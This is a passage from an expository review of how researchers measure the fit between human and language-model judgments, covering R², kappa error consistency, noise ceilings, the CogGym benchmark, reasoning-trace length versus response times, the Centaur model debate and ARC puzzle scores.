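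How much a shift in the answers matters depends on the scale. A strength rating of 60 has no fixed meaning, and people use the scale differently, so a researcher may reasonably care only about the order and spacing of the ratings. But the probability of saying yes has a fixed meaning, and moving it from 20 to 60 percent turns a typical rejection into a typical acceptance.

R² also depends on which problems the test includes. If people readily accept half the arguments and reject the rest, a model that separates the two groups will get a high R² even if its ratings within each group are unrelated to people's. In the property induction study, a single pooled R² could have hidden GPT-4's mismatch with people on some conclusions about all mammals.

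With few problems, R² can be fairly high by chance. Two unrelated columns of *n* numbers have an average R² of about 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.33 for four problems and 0.05 for twenty. The worst learner in the Zendo comparison, which used twenty averages, had an R² of 0.05, no better than unrelated numbers would average.

### Spread and individual choices

A model's average rating can match the human average even when its individual ratings differ from people's. If half the participants rate an argument at 0 and half at 100, the average is 50, and a model that always answers 50 matches it exactly, although no participant gave that answer. To detect this, researchers compare the full distributions of answers.

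For answers on a rating scale, researchers can use the earth mover's distance. This treats each set of answers as earth piled along the scale. The distance is the share of earth that has to move to turn one pile into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. In this example, all the earth moves half the length of the scale, so the distance is 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is more suitable for unordered options, which have no distance between them. If people split evenly between two options and a model always picks the same one, the divergence is 0.31. The divergence is a poor choice for ratings because it treats 49 and 50 as no more alike than 0 and 50.

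Another approach is to measure the probability that the model gave to each choice people made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the data. Suppose seven of ten people say yes to a question. One model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent, another 50 percent and a third 99 percent. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the ten answers is 54 percent for the first model, 50 percent for the second and 25 percent for the third. The third model agrees with the majority but scores lower than the second because it gives three of the ten answers a probability of only 1 percent. A model that gives any actual answer a probability of zero gets a likelihood of zero for the entire data set. Adding a small rate of random guessing, as the Bayesian program for the wudsy task does, prevents this.

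Likelihood is calculated from each person's choices, so it can reveal differences that disappear in a group average. For example, ten people might learn a rule over ten trials. Each guesses at first, then suddenly grasps the rule and makes no more mistakes, but each does so on a different trial. The group's accuracy rises smoothly from 50 to 100 percent. A model whose confidence grows by five points per trial would match this curve exactly, even though none of the ten people learned gradually.

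Averaging over models can create the same illusion. According to *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, some models interpret "if" the same way in every sentence. Pooled answers from such models could show a humanlike mixture of interpretations that no single model produces.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an analysis of individual decisions can add. In the study's game, one of four buttons lights up red 90 percent of the time and the other three 50 percent. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. People were right in about 61 percent of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. An ideal player would have been right in 68 percent.

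To find out where each player lost points, Guiomar and colleagues kept the player's tests but replaced its final answer with the best one the evidence allowed. The improvement in score measures how badly the player used its evidence, and the remaining gap to the ideal player measures how badly it chose its tests. Several reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model chose worse tests than people did. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a simple decision model to each player's choices. One parameter shows whether the player overweights recent or early evidence. Two players with the same success rate can differ on this parameter, so it is more useful than the success rate for testing the process claim.

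### Agreement on errors

When problems have right answers, we can ask whether two systems fail on the same ones. Counting the problems that both get right or both get wrong is not enough, because two accurate systems will match on most problems anyway. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent of problems (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will match on 68 percent.

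Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two systems agree on 80 percent of problems, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In this example, the two systems are both wrong on 10 of 100 problems, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Psychologists have long used kappa to measure agreement between people who classify the same material, including people who code reasoning traces.

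Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare people with image-recognition networks, and called the result error consistency. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while people and ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of only 0.07. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, matched people no better than ResNet-50 did, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

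Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Similar errors are not sufficient because two systems can give the same answers by different steps, as Marr's cash registers do. But "necessary" is too strong. Two people who use the same strategy and make mistakes only when their attention lapses will make unrelated errors, so their kappa will be near 0. The kappa of 0.33 between people is therefore a better standard for judging a model than the theoretical maximum of 1.

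A large difference in accuracy also limits kappa. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of problems and people are right on 70 percent. Even if people miss every problem the model misses, they agree with the model on only 75 percent of problems, and kappa cannot exceed 0.22. A low kappa between people and a very accurate model may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes.

The measure is noisy as well. In the earlier example of 100 problems, if the two systems had shared 7 errors instead of 10, kappa would have been 0.19 instead of 0.375. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and image networks is probably real, but that the measure isn't stable enough to rank one network above another. It recommends estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping (recomputing kappa on many random resamples of the data).

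Kappa for errors requires an answer key, which most property induction tasks lack, but it suits tasks such as choosing the better of two explanations. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people and several models 160 such problems. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

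Arthur compared average accuracy on each problem instead of computing kappa. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this overlap as evidence that the models reasoned about the problems rather than memorizing the answers. But when people split almost evenly between two explanations, the official answer may be doubtful, and some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable responses to a bad question.

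### How good a fit could be

People disagree with one another and answer somewhat differently on different days, so even a perfect model of human judgment would not match a sample of human answers exactly. The noise ceiling is the best fit we could expect from any model. We need it to interpret a model's score, because an R² of 0.6 could be nearly perfect on one test and poor on another.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling from split-half reliability. They divide the participants at random into two groups, average each group's answers to every question, and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. Each half contains only half the participants, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two full-sized samples:

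corrected *r* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Here that is 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89, and its square is 0.79. If we tested another group of the same size, its averages should match the original ones with an R² of about 0.79. A model that gave the true averages for the whole population would have an expected R² of 0.89, because only the human side of the comparison would contain noise. Some papers report the squared figure as the ceiling and others the unsquared one, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

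With a large sample, the reliability ceiling can be near 1 even when participants agree little with each other, because the average of a thousand scattered ratings is very stable. A test of whether a model behaves like an individual person needs a different baseline, such as how well one participant's answers predict another's.

A low ceiling means that the test can't tell good models from bad ones, as with Han and colleagues' two-premise arguments about whole categories.

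### CogGym

Most of the studies discussed so far used one or two tasks. *CogGym*, which Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the same measures to 258 experiments from 100 papers. Over 30 laboratories contributed. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about causes, physical objects, other people's minds, morality and language.

The experiments came in many software formats, and rewriting them as prompts could easily have changed them. Wu and colleagues had an AI agent turn each one into a structured file containing the instructions, trials, response options and human data. Each file produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models. A researcher compared the web page with the original experiment and sent corrections to the agent until the two matched, which took about an hour per experiment. Other checks compared the file with the paper, the original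 code and the data on ten points, including the number and order of trials and the meaning of the response scale. Wu and colleagues also asked the original experimenters for reviews.

They then tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, running each model ten times on every trial. For each experiment they computed the R² between each model's average answers and people's, then averaged over experiments. The "random" column shows the score for answering at random.

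| Format | Best model, all experiments | Best model, experiments with a reliability estimate | People | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in every case except the 0.60, where xAI's Grok 4.3 scored highest. The human figures are squared split-half correlations after the Spearman–Brown correction, so an ideal model could score slightly higher, at about 0.96 on text. Wu and colleagues could estimate the human figures only for experiments with enough individual answers, so the fairest comparison uses the model's score on those same experiments, which lowers the best video result from 0.43 to 0.23. Only the Gemini and Qwen models have video scores.

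The human figures may be somewhat too high a standard for a new test. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments, the new participants' averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. That gap is smaller than the table suggests, and in three of the 15 experiments Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did.

Wu and colleagues doubt that models differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's answers also tended to match people's more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments are too few to be conclusive, and they don't cover the many questions in CogGym that have no right answer.

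### CogGym's results by topic, size and date

Gemini matched people's answers least closely on physical reasoning, where its average R² was 0.33 with images and 0.24 with video. It did better on other topics, including causal reasoning. But an experiment's topic didn't predict its result well. Within a topic, and sometimes within a single paper, the same model fitted one experiment almost perfectly and another hardly at all. A good average on causal problems therefore doesn't mean that a model will match people on a specific causal task, such as blicket detectors.

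Concept learning has no separate score, but one of its trials is among the examples of severe disagreement. In a version of the number game, people saw 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of the 11 participants said yes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people were also considering numbers in the teens and thirties. Tenenbaum's size principle explains why this is sensible. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so each example is twice as likely under the narrower range, and three examples favor it by 2³, or 8 to 1. The models behaved like o1-mini in Bazigaran and Sohn's study. Wu and colleagues chose this trial because the disagreement was so large, so it illustrates a possible failure but can't be used to estimate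 how often such failures occur.

Larger models matched people's answers more closely. Among models with publicly available weights, the correlation between size and R² was about 0.8 on text. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.08, and the 35-billion-parameter version scored 0.49. Newer models also did better, but they tend to be larger. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for size, release date made no reliable difference on text or images and only a small one on video. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52 on text, and the much later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. Scores on mathematics, science and coding tests rose far more steeply over the same period. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers explains the difference.

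Gemini and Claude usually matched people's answers well or badly on the same experiments, so the causes of the mismatch are probably not specific to one company's model. Geirhos and colleagues had found something similar in image networks, whose errors were more consistent with each other than people's were.

### The narrow spread of sampled answers

CogGym also shows that a model can match people's average answers without matching how much their answers vary. When Wu and colleagues sampled repeated answers at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2's answers to a question varied 72 percent as much as people's, compared with 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 percent for Gemma 4 and 10 percent for Claude Opus. Taking more samples made no difference to the fit with average answers. Gemma's R² on text stayed between 0.48 and 0.49 whether it answered 5 times or 50.

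Wu and colleagues compared the models' predictions of how people would answer with the distribution of people's actual answers, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The best score on text was 0.10. Two halves of the human sample scored 0.05 when compared with each other, and a model that spreads its answers evenly over all the options scored 0.28.

When Gemini's own repeated answers were used instead of its predictions, the median score on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, which is about as far from the human distribution as an even spread would be. Some of that distance arises because ten samples can't reproduce a smooth distribution, but much of it must come from the narrow spread of Gemini's answers. For a researcher who wants to use model runs in place of participants, this score is the relevant one, not the score for predictions.

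CogGym has other limits. Its main measure is R², so a model whose ratings are all too high can still score well. It does not yet include tasks in which what participants see depends on their earlier answers, which excludes Wason's task and blicket machine experiments in which participants choose their own tests. The newest model it covers dates from April 2026. It also leaves out response times, which many psychologists consider better evidence of how people reason than the answers.

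### Response times and the length of reasoning traces

If two systems work through a problem in similar steps, the problems that slow one down should also slow the other. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's reasoning trace on seven kinds of problem. Tokens are a more useful measure than seconds here because a model's speed depends mainly on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In the ARC challenge, the solver works out a transformation from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one.

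Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarize the results for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between the model's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and any system that works in steps will probably need more steps for an ARC puzzle than for an arithmetic problem.

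Question length is a confound because people need time to read, and a longer question may also lead a model to write more. In Arthur's experiment on explanations, question length correlated 0.67 with people's response times. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove from each measure whatever question length predicts and then correlate what is left. These ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could have been due to chance. Because traces vary randomly, a single run can underestimate the match. Averaging 25 runs at a higher temperature raised the partial correlation for gpt-oss-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

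Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that trace length may not measure effort. They varied the length of gpt-oss-120B's traces, and in one condition removed them entirely, but accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that the model learned to write more about problems that look hard because its training material paired such problems with longer solutions. If so, the correlation between trace length and human response times would reflect how people write about problems, not how the model solves them.

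The experiment is good evidence that much of the trace was unnecessary on those tasks. It is less certain that the models write long traces for hard problems because they copy the long solutions in their training material. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which models learned to imitate the traces of a reasoning model. The imitators still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators. If copying were the whole explanation, the imitators should have kept the correlation. Hu and Wang also found that trace length reflected fairly small differences in the difficulty of arithmetic. Harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, led to longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons.

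Hu and Wang's other main result is harder to interpret. They ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the correlation with human response times stayed almost the same. But on arithmetic the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces, so there was little reason to expect a different correlation. They conclude that training, not the effort setting, determines how a model distributes its tokens among problems.

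The results on ARC puzzles matter most for induction, since the solver has to infer a rule from examples. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed data from de Varda and colleagues and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between models' trace lengths and people's response times on these puzzles. It also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early, while models wrote longer traces when they failed. So although people and models may both spend longer on hard puzzles, extra time on a given puzzle tends to go with success for people and failure for models. However, the data contained only one scored attempt per model on each puzzle, so the model result compares different models, and some of the difference could arise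 if weaker models write more.

The correlation doesn't hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared reasoning models with people on 50 items made of invented words and found no general match, although one model, o4-mini, showed some positive correlations.

De Varda and colleagues have replied to their critics that the match concerns what problems demand of a solver and doesn't establish a shared algorithm. In Marr's terms, it is evidence at the computational level. A correlation that survives controls for question length supports a version of the pattern claim in which the problems that are harder for people are also harder for models, in addition to the answers matching. To support the process claim, a researcher would need a more specific prediction, such as which step of an ARC puzzle takes longest.

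A model's uncertainty can also be used instead of trace length to predict response times, because people usually take longer when several answers seem plausible. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* does this with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, by measuring how evenly its probabilities are spread over the available options.

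## What a close fit shows when a model was trained to match

Researchers can improve a model's fit by training it on people's answers, as Loo and colleagues did when they tuned Gemma on human labels for the wudsy task. A close fit is then less surprising, because the training rewards matching people. We learn more from the fit when it extends further beyond the training data and when simpler models don't match people as well.

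The largest attempt of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. Their paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started a dispute about what we can learn about the mind from such a model.

### How Binz and colleagues trained and tested Centaur

Binz and colleagues first rewrote 160 published experiments as text. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Each document gives the instructions and then every trial from one person's session. Many of the experiments involve induction. In one, people sort shapes such as "a small white triangle" into two categories and are told the right answer each time, much as in the wudsy task. In others, called bandit tasks, they choose repeatedly between slot machines and have to work out which pays best.

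The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They froze its original weights and added adjustable ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. The model read each session in full, but only its predictions of the person's responses counted in training. If the person pressed R, the algorithm adjusted the new weights to make R more probable at that point. Centaur learned to predict a participant's next response from everything that participant had seen and done so far.

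For the main test, Binz and colleagues kept 10 percent of the participants out of the training data. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the task-specific models in all but one experiment. The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to people's responses.

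| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Bandit task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. Psych-101 had bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It had no logical reasoning problems, so the test that used them is the furthest from the training data.

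Fine-tuning helped in every case, but some of the task-specific models used for comparison were weak. On the three-option task, the task-specific model's 38 percent is barely better than the 33 percent that guessing would give. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a two-option task and reused the same settings. Even in familiar experiments, they fitted one set of settings to all participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that this puts the task-specific models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

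Much smaller models also do well on the test with new participants. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen of them on Psych-101. The eight they compared closely, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave new participants' choices typical probabilities of 58 to 60 percent, and a reproduction of Centaur fell in the same range. On eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, these eight models ranged from 36 to 45 percent, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had no training on human choices. Models that perform almost equally on familiar experiments can therefore differ a great deal on new ones.

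The published paper calls Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leaves the theory itself to future work. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) says that an earlier draft went further and called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. The result impressed some outside researchers. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject." Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply to their critics, but some of the tests in their paper bear on the objections.

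### Predicting choices from earlier choices

Someone who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task. A model that has learned this can predict the tenth press without knowing what J stands for. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat task-specific models even when the prompt described no psychological task, and that it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the person's earlier choices.

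In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) ran a similar check on the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. In one of these, people choose which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from points which trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or removed everything except the sequence of button presses. Centaur still beat the task-specific models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the button presses.

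Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict the person whose session it is reading. If that person has not always pressed J, a good predictor should ignore an instruction to do so. Removing the instructions doesn't hide the task either, because the record still describes each tree and gives the points the person would have earned by planting it. The result with button presses alone is stronger evidence, because that prompt contains nothing about the task to understand. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt on every task, so it must have been using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

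Oh and Gobet tested how much their own models' performance depends on the details of the stimuli and feedback. They replaced those details with generic placeholders but kept the person's choices. By their measure, this removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned across 27 experiments, and it made the predictions worse than chance. Some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar look of the altered prompts, but a model that relied only on the choices should have lost much less. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a record of choices can be enough to beat a task-specific model on some tasks even if models trained on Psych-101 generally use much more information.

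People may have paid close attention to rewards even if a model predicts their choices well without any reward information. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows this using simulated players whose decision rule was known. In one condition, the players chose among four slot machines according to past rewards, apart from some random choices. Hanbo Xie, a coauthor of the shortcut critique, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on their sessions by a method much like Centaur's. With the rewards in its input, the model gave the players' choices a typical probability of 68 percent. A version trained without rewards still reached 62 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though rewards had driven the choices.

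Xie then paired each player's choices with another player's rewards. The typical probability that the true decision rule assigned to the actual choices fell from 70 to 9 percent, while the probability the model assigned fell only from 68 to 56 percent. With the correct rewards, the model had predicted almost as well as the true rule, but it depended on rewards far less. Because we know the process that produced the choices, we can be sure that the model responds to evidence differently despite its close fit.

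### Running Centaur on its own choices

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice and is then given the person's real choice before predicting the next, so its mistakes don't accumulate. Suppose a person chooses the left of two slot machines for 52 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right one for the remaining 48. A program that always repeats the previous choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it played by itself, starting on the left machine, it would keep choosing that machine even after it stopped paying.

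Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In one task, the better of two machines became the worse one after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama, which Centaur was fine-tuned from, was worse at predicting people's choices but switched more convincingly. This result is less direct than the others because the models were compared with a simulated learner, not with people.

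Their third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is closer to rule induction. People have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning. Psych-101 does not include this test. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A task-specific model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

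Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with better results. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines either once or six times, so exploring is more worthwhile when more choices remain. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and the paper reports similar levels of deliberate exploration. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do, and that its choices did not improve over the session in the same way. Two players can earn the same average reward with different strategies, which may explain part of this conflict, but not why the studies disagree about exploration.

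Centaur also lacks some human limits. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. In Science, O'Grady (2025) describes critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, while Centaur has its entire prompt available. It can learn to imitate forgetting in a familiar memory experiment, but nothing in its design makes it forget when the experiment changes. These are fair tests because the Centaur paper claims that the model can simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be expressed in words.

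### Prediction and explanation

Any serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues object that Centaur's method rules out almost nothing, because the same training would have reproduced even that pattern if it had been in the data. They see Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior that leaves out cognition.

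One of Binz and colleagues' tests partly answers Orr and colleagues' objection. It used a study in which participants tried to predict moves in economic games, made either by other people or by an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy and artificial ones with 35 percent, so the finished model does not predict everything equally well. But the objection is about the training method, which could presumably have produced a good model of the artificial agent from records of its behavior.

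In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results. They tried to show that quite different systems can match people about as well as Centaur. They tested five general-purpose models on the two-step task, the one with the spaceship and magic carpet stories. The models could look up information about the rewards but were not trained on human choices. By the researchers' estimate, the models gave people's choices typical probabilities of 56 to 58 percent, close to Centaur's 60 percent.

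This comparison has two weaknesses. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the ordinary models' probabilities by sampling repeated answers, while Centaur's came directly from the model. The looked-up material also included reward information for the current trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed it, the figures for the two models they retested fell to 50 and 51 percent, about chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can match Centaur under the same conditions. The warning about mechanisms doesn't depend on this experiment, though, and Xie's simulations support that warning better.

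Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur's "cognitive plausibility" at 0.42 out of 1. It gets 0.96 for matching human performance on the two-step task but only 0.17 for structure, which counts for half the total. The structure score depends on four requirements taken from psychology, such as a limited working memory. Centaur fails one because its design has no explicit calculation of where each first choice is likely to lead. But a network can learn a calculation that nobody built into it, so we would have to examine Centaur's internals to find out whether it has learned this one.

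Binz and colleagues' case study shows how a predictive model can help people find explanations. In an earlier experiment, participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formal version of this strategy fitted people's choices better than the original study's three theories, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A simple model that blended the two parts of the strategy, instead of using expert reliability only to break ties, fitted as well as Centaur.

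In this case, the simple model is the explanation, since it describes how people combine the ratings. Centaur helped by showing that the previous version of the simple model had missed something predictable. Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur in much the same way, to estimate the noise ceiling, and only for the types of experiment in the training data.

### Fine-tuning on probabilistic programs

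Zhang and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but they did not train their models on human judgments. They trained them to give the answers that Bayes' rule produces from an explicit set of assumptions, in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short scenario, such as the results of several matches, with questions about it. One might ask how strong a player is, and another which team would win the next match.
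2. A language model writes a small program that states how the unknown quantities, such as strength, produce the observed results.
3. A computer runs the program to find the posterior distribution for each answer on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model to give each number the probability it has in the posterior. If 36 has a posterior probability of 3 percent, the model should give "36" a probability of 3 percent.

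Researchers produced about 15,000 scenarios on sports, healthcare and general topics, with roughly 60,000 questions, and fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the whole distribution worked better than training on its average alone.

Zhang and colleagues held out some underlying patterns of evidence, which they call motifs, from training. In one motif, a person wins consistently but loses a single match. If they had split the scenarios at random, a model could have memorized a type of problem and recognized it under new names. After fine-tuning, the models came closer to the programs' answers even on the held-out motifs. A model trained only on sports also improved on healthcare.

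The researchers then compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's judgments with people's judgments of sports scenarios that were not in its training data. The model's R² with human judgments rose from 0.509 before fine-tuning to 0.775 after. Programs from an earlier project that used the same kind of scenario reached 0.769.

Centaur learned from human choices, so it could pick up anything that made them predictable, including habits unrelated to induction, whereas Llama learned to weigh evidence as the programs do, which didn't guarantee a better match with people. The rise in Llama's match therefore supports the specific hypothesis that people's judgments in these scenarios resemble Bayesian inference from assumptions like those in the programs. The Gemma model that Loo and colleagues tuned on correct labels provides similar evidence, because its training did not directly reward matching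 people's answers.

Human data did influence the experiment indirectly. The earlier project had designed its programs to model human judgments and had tested them against people, so Zhang and colleagues were copying a method they knew fit those judgments. Before fine-tuning, the model often favored particular numbers, such as multiples of ten, so some of the improvement may have come from smoother answers rather than better use of the evidence. To check, one could train another copy of the model on answers that are equally smooth but come from worse inferences, and compare it with the same people. Even if that copy matched them less well, we still wouldn't know whether the fine-tuned model carries out the programs' calculations internally.

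### A rule for judging the fit of a trained model

The conclusions we can draw from a trained model's fit depend on what the researchers trained it on, what they held out, and which rival models they compared it with.

- **Training:** If the model learned from people's answers to similar problems, a close fit mainly shows that those answers are predictable. If it learned from something else, such as correct answers or the output of a program, the fit can be evidence that people's judgments resemble that source.
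- **Held-out cases:** New participants in a familiar experiment can support the pattern claim for that experiment. To support the generalization claim, researchers need to hold out whole problem structures or domains, because a new cover story may change little except the wording.
- **Rivals:** Useful rivals include the same model before fine-tuning, a program that repeats the last choice, a model that sees only the choices, and a task-specific model fitted with equal care. Shah and colleagues add that a match by a single model shows at most that such a match is possible. Comparing versions with different training or components can show which of them the match requires.

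None of these comparisons can establish the process claim, but they can make a claim about inductive reasoning much more convincing. A strong test of Centaur would be to remove every rule-learning experiment from Psych-101, retrain the model, and let it make its own choices in new rule-learning tasks. Researchers could then compare its sessions with those of people, the original Llama, and a Bayesian learner.

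## Comparing the rules that people and models state

A person and a model can reach the same answer by different rules. The most direct way to find out whether they did is to ask each for the rule along with the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using puzzles modeled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the best-known test of abstract reasoning in AI.

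### ARC puzzles and their scores

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver infers the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every cell must be right for the answer to count as correct. In one puzzle, the rule is that every group of fewer than three connected cells of the same color turns green.

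Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge he considered close to innate in people, such as basic geometry, how to count, and the fact that the world contains objects. He argued that this made it fair to compare people with AI systems. Solving the puzzles also depends on preferring simple rules over complicated ones that fit the examples equally well.

People used to score higher than machines on ARC. According to Beger and colleagues, the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of a private set of puzzles, while people had averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover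 the rules and the goal. The table gives scores for three leading models from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't mean a typical person would score 100 percent, because up to ten people tried each puzzle and the designers selected the puzzles partly on these results. The leading models probably solve more of the puzzles than the average person.

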